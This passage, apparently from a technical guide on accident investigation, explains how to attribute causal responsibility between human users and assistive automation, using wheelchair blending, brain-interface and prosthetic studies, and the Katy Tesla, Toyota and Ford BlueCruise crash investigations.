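The investigator should simulate the actual combination first, because that run tests the simulator. If the simulated chair doesn't hit the pillar where the real one did, the other runs can't be relied on. Even a small mismatch limits which conclusions the other runs can support. An α of 0.2 would take the chair past the pillar at +0.48 metres, only 8 centimetres clear, and a simulator accurate to within 10 centimetres can't establish whether that would have been safe.

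A slightly different blending weight would not have prevented the collision. Even with the chair treated as a point, every α from 0.25 to 0.75 produces one. If the chair is 0.6 metres wide, its centre has to stay more than 0.7 metres from the middle of the pillar, and the range grows to roughly 0.06 to 0.94.

A rule that would have prevented this crash might cause others, so the investigator should also run it on the chair's ordinary recorded trips. The replacement rule should be one the designers could have used when they built the chair.

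Replay becomes harder once the altered run leaves the recorded path, because the sensor log only shows the corridor from the chair's actual positions. A chair passing 0.8 metres to the right would have produced different sensor readings, and its planner might have chosen another route. The investigator therefore has to rebuild the corridor in the simulator and let the planner recompute at every step, since the old readings would not match the chair's new position.

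### What the but-for and Shapley tests leave out

Lawyers commonly ask whether the harm would have happened but for a particular act. If the investigator removes the user's command and gives the machine full control, the chair passes safely on the left, so the user's command was a but-for cause. Removing the machine's command also prevents the harm, so both commands were but-for causes.

The but-for test gives a different answer if the investigator replaces the user's command with a centred joystick and keeps the equal blending. The chair then reaches the pillar at −0.4 metres and still clips its edge, so on this version the user's command was not a but-for cause of the crash. An investigator who uses the test should state what they put in place of the command.

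The Shapley value, from game theory, divides a joint result by adding the parties one at a time in every possible order and averaging the difference each one makes. Suppose the chair stays parked when nobody commands it, doesn't crash under either party's command alone, and crashes under both together. Whichever party is added second makes the whole difference, and each is second in half the orders, so each gets one half.

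The equal split depends on assuming that the chair stays parked when neither party gives a command. If the chair would instead roll straight on, it hits the pillar with neither party steering. Adding one party's command then prevents the crash, and adding the other's causes it again, so each party's contribution, averaged over the two orders, is zero.

The but-for test and the Shapley value both hold the blending rule fixed, so neither can identify it as a cause. The investigator can add the rule as a third element, with "follow the user unless his route is unsafe" as the alternative. The crash then requires the user's command, the machine's command and the equal blending, so all three are but-for causes and each has a Shapley value of one third.

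A one-third share does not make the rule faulty. The stronger argument against it is that the user's safe command led to a crash that a dangerous command would have avoided. With the machine steering for −0.8 metres, equal blending puts the chair at half the user's target minus 0.4 metres. To pass on the right, he would have had to steer for more than +1.6 metres, twice as far out as he did. He could also have steered to the machine's side, but he had no reason to unless he knew its plan. If he had aimed straight into the pillar, at −0.2 metres, the blending would have carried him safely past it at −0.5.

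### How the machine's guess about the goal shapes its command

In the pillar example, the machine's command is independent of the user's. In assistive robots, the machine's command usually depends partly on the user's input, because the robot has to recognise what the person intends before it can help (*Gaze-Based Intention Estimation for Shared Autonomy in Pick-and-Place Tasks*).

*Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field* (2026) sets out the standard method in three steps. The robot begins by updating its belief about each possible goal g:

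P_t(g) ∝ P(a_h | s, g) · P_(t−1)(g)

The new probability of a goal is proportional to its old probability multiplied by the probability that a person with that goal would take the action a_h in the current situation s. Suppose a robot arm starts by treating a cup and a spoon as equally likely goals, and the person pushes the joystick in a way that is three times as likely if they want the cup as if they want the spoon. The probability of the cup rises from 50 to 75 per cent, and a second such push raises it to 90 per cent.

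Next, the robot computes an action for each goal and averages these actions, weighting each by the probability of its goal. Finally, it blends the average with the person's command, giving the average a weight that depends on the confidence level of its prediction.

The second step can cause a blending failure before the person's command enters the calculation. If one possible goal lies to the left of the pillar and another to the right, and the robot assigns them equal probability, the two routes average to straight ahead. The machine-alone run then crashes, and an investigator might blame the route planner. Replaying the route for each goal separately would show that both routes were safe. The blending weight offers some protection, since the robot should take a smaller share of control when its estimate of the goal is uncertain.

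The person's input also affects the result in two ways, directly through the blend and indirectly through the machine's belief about the goal. "Machine alone" can therefore mean two different runs. The investigator can keep the belief as recorded and give the machine full control, which tests whether its final command was safe. Or the investigator can remove the person's input from the beginning, which shows what the machine would have done without them. Often it would have done nothing, because it would have had no information about the goal.

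To test the inference itself, the investigator does another run with the robot's belief set to the person's actual goal, as far as other evidence establishes it, and everything else unchanged. If the harm no longer occurs, the wrong inference contributed to it.

Some robots never settle on one goal. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (2017) points out that a robot may not be able to predict the goal confidently until the user has nearly reached it, so waiting for confidence means giving little help. The robot can often help earlier. If two cups stand side by side, for example, moving the hand towards both helps whichever one the user wants.

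The method treats the task as a partially observable Markov decision process, a model of decisions in which a relevant fact, here the user's goal, is hidden. Solving the model exactly takes too much computation, so the robot estimates the penalty each action would incur if it knew the goal, repeats this for every goal, and picks the action with the lowest average penalty. Averaging penalties avoids the problem with averaging routes, because driving into the pillar carries a high penalty whichever side the user wants to reach.

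*Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell, 2015) compared hindsight optimization with a method that predicts one goal and then blends the user's command with the robot's. Users finished faster and gave less input with hindsight optimization, but their ratings were mixed, and they described a trade-off between speed and control. A log from a robot that uses hindsight optimization may contain no single predicted goal, so the investigator needs the probability of every goal and the cost of every action the robot considered.

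### Measuring the person's share with entropy

Replay shows which changes would have prevented the harm. Some researchers have tried to go further and calculate how much each side contributed. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, define the person's causal responsibility as the share of uncertainty about the outcome that remains once the machine's part is known:

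Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

Z is the outcome, and Y is everything the machine measured, inferred and selected. H is entropy, here a measure of uncertainty in bits. The result is 1 if Y gives no information about Z and 0 if Y determines Z.

Suppose a wheelchair passes obstacles on the left and right equally often, so there is one bit of uncertainty about which side it will take. If the machine's plan matches the side taken 90 per cent of the time, whether left or right, knowing the plan leaves about 0.47 bits of uncertainty, and the person's share is 47 per cent.

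Douer and Meyer applied the model to autonomous weapons and found that the human share is often low even when designers assign people major functions. A low figure can be a useful warning about a design, but it is less useful after an accident because the calculation needs many comparable events under stable conditions. Entropy cannot be measured from a single crash, and the calculation does not work properly while a user is still learning or getting tired.

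The formula can also mislead when a machine infers its user's goal. If a planner always picks the side the user pushes towards, its plan predicts the outcome perfectly, so the user's share comes out at zero even though the user chose the side every time. The formula measures how well the machine's record predicts the outcome, and in this case that record reflects the user's choices.

In *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019) applied the model to a dairy in Israel. A sensor alerts the control room when one of 30 milk tanks is empty, and the operator presses a button to flush the tank with detergent. About once a month, a faulty sensor reports that a full tank is empty. Since each tank empties nearly five times a day, 99.975 per cent of alerts are true.

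Operators estimated that they could tell from memory whether a tank was empty 90 per cent of the time. Even when an operator believes the tank is full, the alert is right in 99.8 per cent of cases. Flushing a full tank costs 5,040 shekels on average, and climbing up to check an empty one costs 750. The best policy is therefore to obey every alert. An operator who does so contributes nothing beyond the sensor's alert, so his calculated responsibility is zero. The managers who judged a case of this kind nevertheless held the operator fully responsible.

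Zero is a sensible answer about the policy, but it may be wrong about a particular accident because the calculation averages over all alerts. In the case the managers judged, the most important fact it leaves out is that the shift supervisor had filled the tank about half an hour before the alert, and a full tank normally lasts four hours. Anyone who remembered that would have had much better evidence than the 90 per cent figure reflects. The supervisor was out of the room, and the operator may not have known.

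### Judging a single decision

Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, added two measures for single events in which the person made the final choice. The first concerns information. It compares the probabilities a rational person would reach from the machine's information alone (x_S), from their own observation alone (x_H), and from both together (x):

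Resp(x) = D(x, x_S) / (D(x, x_S) + D(x, x_H))

D is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical probability distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. The person's share is 1 if the combined estimate equals the person's own and 0 if it equals the machine's.

The second measure concerns the action. It compares the expected value U of what the person did with that of the best available action:

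Reasonableness = e^U(chosen) / e^U(best)

In one of their examples, a person has to accept "signals" and reject "noise", and 20 per cent of items are signals. An alarm goes off for 69 per cent of signals and 7 per cent of noise. It goes off for one item, which by itself would make that item 72 per cent likely to be a signal. What the person sees would by itself put the chance at 1 per cent. Together, the two sources put it at 8 per cent. The distance from the combined estimate is 0.58 for the alarm's estimate and 0.16 for the person's, so the person's share of the information is 79 per cent.

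A correct decision earns 10 points, accepting noise loses 10, and rejecting a signal loses 20. If the probability of a signal is 8 per cent, rejecting has an expected value of 7.6 and accepting has one of −8.4. If the person rejects the item and it turns out to be a signal, the decision still scores 1 for reasonableness, because it was the best choice on the evidence at the time. Someone can therefore overrule a machine, supply most of the information behind the decision and be wrong, but still have acted reasonably.

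The calculation requires the alarm's error rates, the frequency of signals, the value of each outcome and what the person saw. Logs rarely record what the person saw. The information measure also assumes that the person combined the evidence perfectly, so it describes an ideal operator in their position.

A reasonableness score of 1 means that the person chose the best option, but lower scores also depend on the units of the payoffs. Dividing every payoff by ten leaves the choice the same, yet it raises the score for accepting the item from almost zero to about 0.2. An investigator should therefore report the expected values instead.

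Neither measure fits the pillar crash, where the commands were blended equally and neither side's choice decided the result. Both measures assume that the person's choice decided what happened, and Douer and Meyer assign the person zero contribution where the machine alone decided.

### Counting the moves that remained

George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2023), in *Feasible Action-Space Reduction as a Metric of Causal Responsibility*, start from the idea that an agent who restricts another's safe options bears some responsibility for what happens to it. They count the moves that would not lead to a collision:

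FeAR = (n_default − n_actual) / n_default

Here n_actual is the number of safe moves the second agent had, and n_default is the number it would have had if the first agent had made an agreed default move. A positive score means the first agent's move was more restrictive than the default, and a negative score means it was less restrictive.

In the simplest case, two agents on a narrow lane step towards each other and collide. Each step is compared with a default of standing still. The first agent's step reduces the second's safe moves from six to five, a score of 0.17. The second agent's step reduces the first's from four to three, a score of 0.25. The second agent's score is higher because the first agent had fewer safe moves to begin with.

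The choice of default can reverse the finding. If traffic in the lane is supposed to keep moving two cells to the right at each turn, the same collision gives the first agent −0.25 and the second 0.5, so the first agent now counts as considerate. Investigators would therefore have to agree on what each party should normally have done before they calculated anything, and the parties may dispute that.

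George and colleagues designed the measure for separate bodies, such as cars at a junction, whereas a wheelchair user and his software control the same chair. An investigator could adapt it by counting the steering targets that would have kept the chair from hitting the pillar. Suppose the user can choose any target from −1.2 to +1.2 metres in steps of 0.2, and by default the machine steers for the same target as he does. Eight of the thirteen targets are then safe. If the machine instead steers for −0.8 metres and the two commands are blended equally, six are safe, a quarter fewer, so the machine's effect on the user scores 0.25. By symmetry, the user's effect on the machine also scores 0.25.

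The score is low even though the machine restricted him badly. All six remaining targets are on the machine's side, and he has lost every target on his own side. The measure counts all moves equally, whichever the person wanted. It also covers only a single instant and doesn't account for what either party knew. The computation it requires grows exponentially with the number of agents, though this matters little with only two.

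### Structural causal models

A structural causal model describes an event as a set of equations, one for each relevant variable. The investigator sets one variable to a chosen value and recalculates those that depend on it. The four replays of the pillar crash are a simple use of such a model, with variables for the two commands, the rule and the chair's position.

Structural models help where the but-for test fails. When the user and the machine both command a gripper to open, and either command alone is enough, removing just one would not keep it closed. Under the but-for test, then, neither command counts as a cause. With a structural model, the investigator can ask whether the user's command would have mattered if the machine had not given one. It would have, so the user's command counts as a cause.

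The computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern quantified this idea in 2004. An agent's degree of responsibility is 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other changes needed before the agent's action makes a difference. In the gripper example, one other change is needed, so each party gets one half. In the pillar crash, no other change is needed, so each command gets 1, as does the blending rule if the model includes it. These figures need not add up to 1 because they are not shares of responsibility.

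In their original paper, Douer and Meyer object that this measure is deterministic, and that people and machines usually depend on each other instead of acting as pure substitutes or complements. Determinism matters less for a past accident, because the commands are already known. A more serious problem is that the result depends on which variables the investigator includes, so an investigator who leaves out the blending rule cannot find that it was a cause.

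Recent work has extended these models to people and AI systems acting in turn. *Agent-Specific Effects* (2024), by Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, measures how much of an action's effect passes through the responses of other agents. One test used a simulated hospital in which an AI recommends sepsis treatment and a clinician can overrule it. A bad recommendation may do harm directly or by changing what the clinician does later, and the method measures these effects separately. In *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), Qi, Schölkopf and Jin argue that methods based on actual causation and Shapley values put too much blame on whoever contributed most. Their model also accounts for what each party could have been expected to know. Researchers can specify how every agent responds in a simulator, but after a real accident, the equation describing the person's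 responses is the hardest to obtain.

| Measure | What it needs | Result for the pillar crash | Where it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| But-for test | Both commands, the rule and a working simulator | Both commands, and the rule if varied | Names nobody when either command alone would have caused the harm |
| Shapley value | The outcome for every combination of parties | One half each, or one third each with the rule | Depends on what happens when nobody steers |
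| ResQu | Many similar events in stable conditions | None for a single event | Gives the user zero if the machine copies him |
| Retrospective ResQu | Error rates, payoffs and what the person saw | Does not apply | Describes an ideal decision-maker |
| Feasible action-space reduction | Positions, possible moves and an agreed default | 0.25 each, in adapted form | Ignores which moves the person wanted |
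| Structural model, 1/(N + 1) | Equations for every relevant variable | 1 for each command, and 1 for the rule if included | Cannot identify a cause that the model omits |

For most investigations, the four replays and a clear statement of what each one changed will be more useful than any of the scores. The scores summarise the same comparisons, and a reader who sees "50 per cent" may not realise that the figure depends on an assumption about a parked chair.

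### Would the person have done the same without help?

The main objection to replay is that people respond to the assistance they are getting. The wheelchair user may have steered for +0.8 metres because he felt the chair pulling left and was fighting it, and without the pull he might have steered for +0.5. Or he might have approached the pillar more slowly if he hadn't trusted the obstacle avoidance. The user-alone run shows only what his recorded command would have done, and he might have acted differently without the assistance.

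The objection matters little over periods shorter than a person's reaction time. If the machine's share jumped 0.15 seconds before the impact, the user's recorded command would almost certainly have been the same without the jump. But over a ten-second approach to the pillar, he had time to respond to the machine repeatedly.

For longer periods, an investigator can replace the recorded input with a model of the user. The model is fitted to earlier trips to predict how he steers at a given position and speed, so its input changes as the altered run diverges from the original. If the simulated user clears the pillar in 90 of 100 runs without assistance, the investigator can report that figure and its uncertainty. However, the earlier trips must include some with the assistance switched off, because otherwise the investigator has no data on how he steers without it.

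The other approach is to put the person back in the chair with a foam pillar and switch the assistance on and off without telling him when it is on. This captures real responses, but to a different situation. He now expects a pillar, he remembers the crash, and he may know that the result will affect a claim. A retest can show what he tends to do, and repeated trials can narrow the range of likely responses. Neither can recover the choice he would have made on the day, so the finding should be a probability.

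### The UCLA copilot

Experiments that switch assistance on and off show how much difference it makes on average. Engineers at the University of California, Los Angeles, did this with a brain interface that reads signals through an electrode cap. *Non-invasive brain-machine interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes tests with three healthy people and a man with no movement in his legs. He moved a cursor left, right or up by attempting to move his left leg, right leg or both, and down by keeping still.

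Lee and colleagues gave an AI program, which they call a copilot, the cursor's position and the decoded velocity, but not the brain signals. It estimated how likely each target was and pulled the cursor towards each one in proportion to that likelihood. They trained it on simulated decoder output, and it still worked when real people used it. This supports using simulated users to test an assistance system, though it doesn't show that a simulation can predict one person's choice.

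With the copilot, the paralysed man hit 4.3 times as many targets a minute as without it, though the published paper's abstract, as quoted in Special Education Today, gives 3.9. The healthy participants hit about 2.3 times as many. The copilot made no significant difference to how long the cursor took to first touch the target, but the median time needed to settle on it afterwards fell from 4.74 seconds to 0.05. Most of the measurable gain therefore came at the end of the movement, when the cursor had to stay on a small target for half a second. If such a cursor selected the wrong button, the investigator should look closely at what kept it on that button.

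Lee and colleagues note that the copilot inferred the right goal on every successful trial, but a trial could hardly succeed otherwise. An investigator would want to know how often the copilot inferred the wrong goal on the trials that failed.

The same participants also used a robot arm to pick up a named block and put it on a named cross. The supplement to the published paper, *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (2025), gives the number of successful trials.

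| Participant | Without copilot | With copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Paralysed man | 0 of 32 | 10 of 32 |
| Healthy participant H1 | 10 of 32 | 25 of 32 |
| Healthy participant H2 | 3 of 16 | 8 of 16 |
| Healthy participant H4 | 12 of 32 | 30 of 32 |

The paralysed man's ten successes depended on the copilot in a way the cursor results did not, because he failed all 32 attempts without it. Those failures are still consistent with a true unaided success rate of up to about 9 per cent. In a longer task, he moved four blocks in a set order and could correct mistakes. He ended with 93 per cent of the blocks in the right place, but a typical sequence took him 392 seconds, compared with 136 for the healthy participants.

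In return, the participants gave up the decision to grasp. Without the copilot, they had to hold the arm still over a block to pick it up. With the copilot, the arm automatically grasped a block once it came within 2.54 centimetres, and released what it was holding once it came that close to a cross. A "block grasped" log entry would therefore show only that the user had steered the arm near a block. If the arm picked up something the user meant to pass over, the decoder could not have misread a grasp command, because there would be none.

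The supplement also gives a small real example of what changing the rule can reveal. In four of the man's seven long sequences, the arm used a stricter rule that also considered which way he was steering. Once it failed to pick up the right block and took a wrong one, and twice it failed to put a block down on a cross it had reached. The supplement attributes all three errors to the stricter rule. Under the simpler rule, distance alone would have triggered the action, but the arm would also grasp any block he happened to pass, so the simpler rule would probably replace one kind of error with another.

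### The Utah hand

At the University of Utah, Marshall Trout, Jacob George and colleagues fitted a commercial bionic hand with fingertips that sense pressure and nearby objects. A neural network uses the sensors to move each finger to the right distance for a firm grasp, and the hand continuously blends these movements with those indicated by the wearer's muscle signals. According to Nature Asia's *Shared control boosts dexterity in bionic hands* (2025), nine people with intact limbs and four amputees tested it on tasks such as moving eggs, picking up paper and drinking from a mug. They controlled grip force and position more precisely with the blend than with either human or machine control alone, and reported less mental effort.

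The Utah hand comparison covers three of the four runs in the pillar example, with live users instead of recordings. The combination did better than either command alone, unlike in the pillar crash, where the commands were each safe alone but unsafe together.

Reports differ on how often participants succeeded without the AI. Trout told Michigan Public (2025) that participants trying to drink from a cup "crushed it or dropped it every single time." *Scientists built an AI co-pilot for prosthetic bionic hands* gives a success rate of 10 to 20 per cent without the AI and 80 to 90 per cent with it. By either account, most of the participants' success with the AI was due to its help.

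The wearer gives up some control over the fingers. The Utah team designed the combination of wearer and network commands to allow for someone wanting a different grasp or wanting to drop the object. In the University of Utah's *U engineers give a bionic hand a mind of its own*, Trout says they did not want "the user fighting the machine for control." The success rates do not measure how quickly a wearer can make the hand let go when the network's commands are keeping it closed.

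These results also make the user-alone run harder to interpret. Suppose the Utah hand crushes a cup and cuts its wearer while the assistance is on. Replaying the muscle signal without the assistance would probably crush the cup too, as usually happened in the tests. Under a but-for test, the machine would not count as a cause, and the wearer would seem to be at fault. But the wearer may have squeezed as usual and relied on the hand to limit the force, as its designers intended. For a device like this, the investigator should compare the accident with what the assistance normally achieves from the same kind of signal.

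## Reconstructing driver-assistance crashes

Cars record more about shared control than most wheelchairs or prostheses do, but many log entries show only what the car did. While a driver-assistance system is on, the driver and the software act on the same steering column, motor and brakes. An entry such as "steering angle 12 degrees right" could come from the driver swerving or from the software following a bend. An investigator has to separate the driver's commands from the software's before working out the order in which they occurred.

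### Separating the driver's commands from the system's

Steering torque is the most useful record for telling the driver's steering from the system's. In most cars with electric power steering, a thin rod called a torsion bar links the steering wheel to the rest of the steering mechanism. The rod twists when the driver turns the wheel, and a sensor measures the twist. The motor that steers the car automatically is further down the mechanism.

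Suppose the wheel turns 12 degrees to the right in half a second. If the torque sensor shows 3 newton-metres to the right just before the wheel moves, the driver turned it. If it shows 0.3 newton-metres to the left during the movement, the motor turned it, and the inertia of the wheel or a resting hand held it back slightly. An investigator can't distinguish these cases if the log records the angle but not the torque.

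In a modern car, a sensor measures the accelerator pedal's position and a computer converts the reading into a request for power. The assistance software can also request power. If the power rises while the pedal reads zero, the request came from the software or from a fault. If the power matches what that pedal position normally produces, the driver's foot is the likelier source.

Slowing down is harder to attribute to the driver or the software. An electric car slows when the driver lifts off the accelerator, so if the log shows speed falling but no braking, the cause may be the driver lifting off, the cruise control or the emergency brake. To tell them apart, the investigator needs records of the brake pedal switch, the brake pressure and the software's braking request.

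A record that the software requested an action also doesn't show that the action happened. The Ford cars discussed below record when the software requests a collision warning, but not whether the driver saw or heard it. Their airbag computers record separately whether automatic emergency braking was switched on and whether the software requested braking. Without both entries, an investigator could not tell whether the driver had turned automatic braking off or the car had detected nothing.

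The timeline can be a table with the impact at time zero and a row for each event, giving its source and how often that source takes a reading. Where a source has no reading, the cell should stay empty. If the accelerator is at 20 per cent in one reading and 100 per cent in the next, half a second later, drawing a smooth line between them would invent evidence about how the driver pressed it.

### The Katy crash

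On 19 June 2026 Michael Butler, 44, was making DoorDash deliveries in a 2025 Tesla Model 3 in Katy, Texas, near Houston. He had switched on Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which steers and controls speed on ordinary streets while the driver watches. The car ran off the end of a residential street at more than 70 miles per hour, where the limit was 30, went through the front wall of a house, and killed Martha Avila, 76.

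The NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), published on 15 July, gives the preliminary findings. Butler had engaged FSD, and the car's data indicated that he "manually overrode" it by pressing the accelerator to 100 per cent. The board described these facts as subject to change and had not determined the probable cause.

The police affidavit and other court records give more detail. The sequence below combines three news reports on these records: KPRC (2026), FOX 26 Houston's *Records claim Katy Tesla crash suspect overrode 'self-driving' mode before fatal incident* and ABC7 Chicago's *Man charged with manslaughter after Tesla crashes into Texas home, killing woman* (2026).

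| When | What the records reportedly show |
|---|---|
| About 8:02 p.m. | Butler finishes a delivery, walking normally and apparently alert |
| Soon afterwards | The car slows almost to a stop, Butler presses the accelerator, and the car rolls through a stop sign |
| At a left turn | FSD signals left and the wheel starts turning left |
| At the same turn | The accelerator reading rises, the wheel turns right, and the car carries on along the street |
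| Within six seconds | The accelerator reading reaches 100 per cent |
| About 8:03 p.m. | The car reaches 73 mph, hits a kerb, leaves the ground and strikes the house |

The records show no use of the brake in the final minute. Butler told investigators that he last remembered driving on Highway 6 with FSD on. He also recalled changing the music and looking at the navigation screen, and according to Reuters he said he had "passed out".

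Some coverage treated the cause as settled. Condon (2026), in *Runaway Tesla that crashed into a grandmother’s living room*, wrote that the finding suggested the software was not to blame, under a headline stating that investigators had found a human steering. NTSB's preliminary findings do not mention who was steering. Engadget's *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* reported that the board had found that the acceleration disabled FSD, but the preliminary findings do not include that either. Covering Katy News was more careful, reporting that the board had not yet said what caused the crash.

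"Overridden" may not mean that FSD was fully off. Marquette Law School's *Updates on the Latest High-Profile Tesla Crash* cites *Benavides*, where Autopilot kept steering while the driver pressed the accelerator. The post expresses uncertainty about whether FSD works the same way. If it does, FSD may still have been steering while Butler controlled the speed.

### Four explanations

The main possibilities are a fault in the system, deliberate acceleration, a pedal slip and a loss of consciousness.

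| Fact | What it favours | Why it doesn't settle the matter |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator at 100% | A foot on the pedal, so any explanation except a fault in FSD's speed control | It gives no reason for the press, and the sensor could be wrong |
| Over 70 mph in a 30 zone | The same, since the speed fits the pedal reading | A false pedal signal would also speed the car up |
| No braking and no attempt to turn away | A slip or loss of consciousness | A driver who was speeding on purpose might have frozen or looked away |
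| Wheel turned left, then right | Deliberate acceleration or a slip, if his hand turned it | FSD may have abandoned the turn because the car was going too fast |
| "Passed out" | Loss of consciousness | A shock or an injury can also leave a gap in memory |
| No sign of seizure, stroke or heart attack | Any explanation except loss of consciousness | A simple faint or a moment of sleep may leave no trace |
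| Searches such as "tesla fsd too timid" | Deliberate acceleration | They date from May and concern FSD's caution, not driving at 73 mph |
| No stuck pedal, loose mat or mechanical fault | Any explanation except a trapped pedal or other mechanical fault | Inspectors examined a badly damaged car |

Together, the phone searches and the press near the stop sign suggest that the driver found FSD slow and pressed the accelerator to speed it up. But that would explain a light press much better than a full one. A driver who wants to save a few seconds on a delivery has no reason to accelerate flat out towards a house, and if he had misjudged his speed, we would expect him to brake at the end.

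A slip more easily explains the missing brake entry, because a driver who mistakes the accelerator for the brake may press harder as the car speeds up. Electrek's *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter in Katy crash* argues that the driver panicked and pressed the wrong pedal, on the theory that drivers who often hurry FSD keep a foot ready over the accelerator. This is plausible, but no published evidence shows where his foot was before the press.

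How the pressure on the accelerator changed over time would help show what the driver intended. FOX 26 Houston and ABC7 Chicago describe the pedal reaching the floor within six seconds, and KPRC reports a steady increase in pressure, but Electrek describes the pedal being held down for six seconds. A sudden stamp would suggest a startled driver reaching for the brake, while a slow press would fit a driver speeding up on purpose, though it could also come from one pressing what he took to be a weak brake. The raw readings should show which account is right.

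If Butler lost consciousness, it happened within a very short period. He was walking at roughly 8:02 and, if the affidavit is right, pressed the accelerator on purpose near the stop sign shortly before the crash. Someone who faints usually goes limp and is less likely to press the pedal to the floor, although the weight of a leg can hold a light pedal down. A seizure can stiffen the leg, but the tests found no evidence of one.

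The negative tests lower the probability of a blackout without excluding it. Suppose, for illustration, that an investigator initially puts the probability of a blackout at 20 per cent, and that the tests would have caught 60 per cent of possible causes. The probability after negative tests is 0.2 × 0.4 divided by (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8), or about 9 per cent. The result depends heavily on how many kinds of blackout the hospital could have detected hours after the crash, so the investigator should ask the doctors for that estimate.

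"System fault" could mean that FSD accelerated the car by itself, or that the technology failed to detect the end of the road and stop. The pedal data are strong evidence against the first claim, but they don't settle the second, which the family makes in its lawsuit, according to TTNews. Whether the car should have stopped depends partly on how Tesla designed the emergency brake to respond to a floored accelerator. Carmakers commonly let a firm press of the accelerator override the emergency brake because they assume the driver has information the car lacks, but that assumption is wrong when the driver's foot slips onto the wrong pedal.

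The published facts make an FSD acceleration fault unlikely, but they are not enough to choose among the other three explanations. They are also consistent with a mixed explanation, in which Butler pressed the accelerator on purpose at the stop sign and by mistake a few seconds later. Steering torque data would show whether his hand turned the wheel to the right, and so whether he was probably conscious at that point. Video of his face or feet would show more, if any exists.

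Prosecutors charged Butler with manslaughter on 1 July, alleging that he recklessly caused the death. In mid-July, Covering Katy News reported that he was still in jail on a $150,000 bond and was next due in court on 10 August. Avila's daughter and son-in-law are suing Butler and Tesla for more than $1 million. Claims Journal's *Tesla Sued After Woman Killed by Car Crashing into Her House* (2026) lists the case as *Justin Barbour v. Tesla*. Their lawyers told FOX 26 Houston that they want to obtain the collision snapshot and analyse it themselves. Tesla failed to produce this type of file in *Benavides*.

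Four days after the crash, Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, wrote publicly that the driver had pressed the accelerator fully and that the pedal stayed down after the impact, according to ABC News' *Texas man charged with manslaughter in Tesla crash that killed a woman* (2026). The NTSB has since confirmed the full press. A pedal that stays down after impact is weak evidence about the driver's state, because the collision throws the body forward.

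### Does a pedal log prove a foot on the pedal?

A pedal entry in a vehicle's log is a sensor reading, and drivers in disputed crashes often insist that they were braking. The most thorough inquiry into such a dispute concerned Toyota, which recalled millions of cars in 2009 and 2010 over floor mats that could trap the accelerator and pedals that could stick. Many owners blamed the electronics instead, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) asked NASA engineers to look for an electronic cause.

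NHTSA read the recorders of 58 Toyotas whose drivers had reported unintended acceleration before a crash. In 35 of the cars, the recorder showed no braking. NASA's engineers reported in 2011 that they had found no electronic fault that explained the complaints. But they found that a combination of two electrical faults in the pedal sensors, within a narrow range of resistance, could imitate a real press of the pedal without triggering a fault code. They had no evidence that this had caused any of the reported crashes.

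In 2013, an Oklahoma jury reached a different conclusion about one car, Jean Bookout's 2005 Camry, which had sped off a highway exit, injuring her and killing her passenger, Barbara Schwarz. Michael Barr, a software expert, testified that a corrupted bit of memory could shut down part of the engine computer's software and leave the throttle open. The jury found Toyota liable and awarded $3 million, and Toyota settled before it could decide on punitive damages. The verdict doesn't show that the fault occurred in other cars, but Barr's analysis identified a weakness in relying on logs. In many cars the crash recorder receives its pedal reading from the engine computer, so one fault could affect both the throttle and the recorded pedal position.

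Later evidence from cameras has mostly supported the logs. In November 2023 an electric taxi crashed into a wall in Seoul, and its 65-year-old driver said he had been pressing the brake. Video from a camera in the footwell showed him pressing and releasing the accelerator six times, then pressing it a seventh time and holding it for 7.9 seconds, over 119 metres, until the car hit the wall at about 61 kilometres per hour. His mistaken account seems to have been sincere.

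The video shows that a driver can repeat the same mistake many times without noticing, which makes the pattern in the Toyota recorders easier to believe. A single video can't establish an error rate, though. People who install footwell cameras may differ from other drivers, and news outlets are more likely to report a dramatic recording. NHTSA estimated in 2015 that pedal errors cause about 16,000 crashes a year in the United States, so a slip is a plausible explanation.

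Few cars have such a camera, so investigators look for evidence that doesn't come from the car's computers. After a car killed nine people near Seoul City Hall in July 2024, forensic examiners matched a mark on the driver's shoe to the accelerator. Street cameras can show whether the brake lights came on, although an electric car's brake lights may also come on when the driver lifts off the accelerator. After a Tesla crashed in Spring, Texas, in April 2021, local officials initially suggested that nobody had been in the driver's seat. NTSB (2021) examined the damaged steering wheel and the recorder data and found that both front seats had been occupied.

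The investigator can also compare the accelerator's sensors, since cars normally have at least two that should agree, and check whether the speed rose as much as the pedal reading predicts. If the sensors agree, the speed matches the reading, the pedal is undamaged and there is a mark on a shoe, then a foot was almost certainly on the pedal. In the Katy crash, the published evidence includes the pedal reading, the speed and the absence of a mechanical fault, which already makes a foot by far the most likely explanation. The investigator cannot tell from these checks which pedal the driver thought he was pressing.

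### The two BlueCruise crashes

The 2024 Ford crashes raise almost the opposite problem, because neither driver pressed anything. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers two collisions involving Mustang Mach-Es running BlueCruise, which steers and controls speed on mapped highways while the driver watches the road with hands off the wheel.

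In San Antonio, Texas, on 24 February, a Ford Mach-E travelling at 74.7 miles per hour hit a Honda that had stopped in the middle lane at night, killing the Honda's driver. In Philadelphia on 3 March, another Mach-E travelling at 72.4 miles per hour hit a Hyundai Elantra that had stopped behind a disabled Toyota Prius. The drivers of the Elantra and the Prius both died, one while standing outside his car and the other while getting out. Neither the Ford's driver nor its software braked or swerved in either crash.

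The design is part of the explanation. Above 65 miles per hour, Ford's adaptive cruise control does not slow for a vehicle that it has never detected moving. Ford chose this to avoid sudden braking for signs and bridges, which sensors can mistake for stopped cars at long range. The owner's manual doesn't mention the limit. The emergency brake operates at highway speeds, but it needs the highest level of confidence from the combined camera and radar. Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect emergency brakes of that generation to reach this level in conditions like these.

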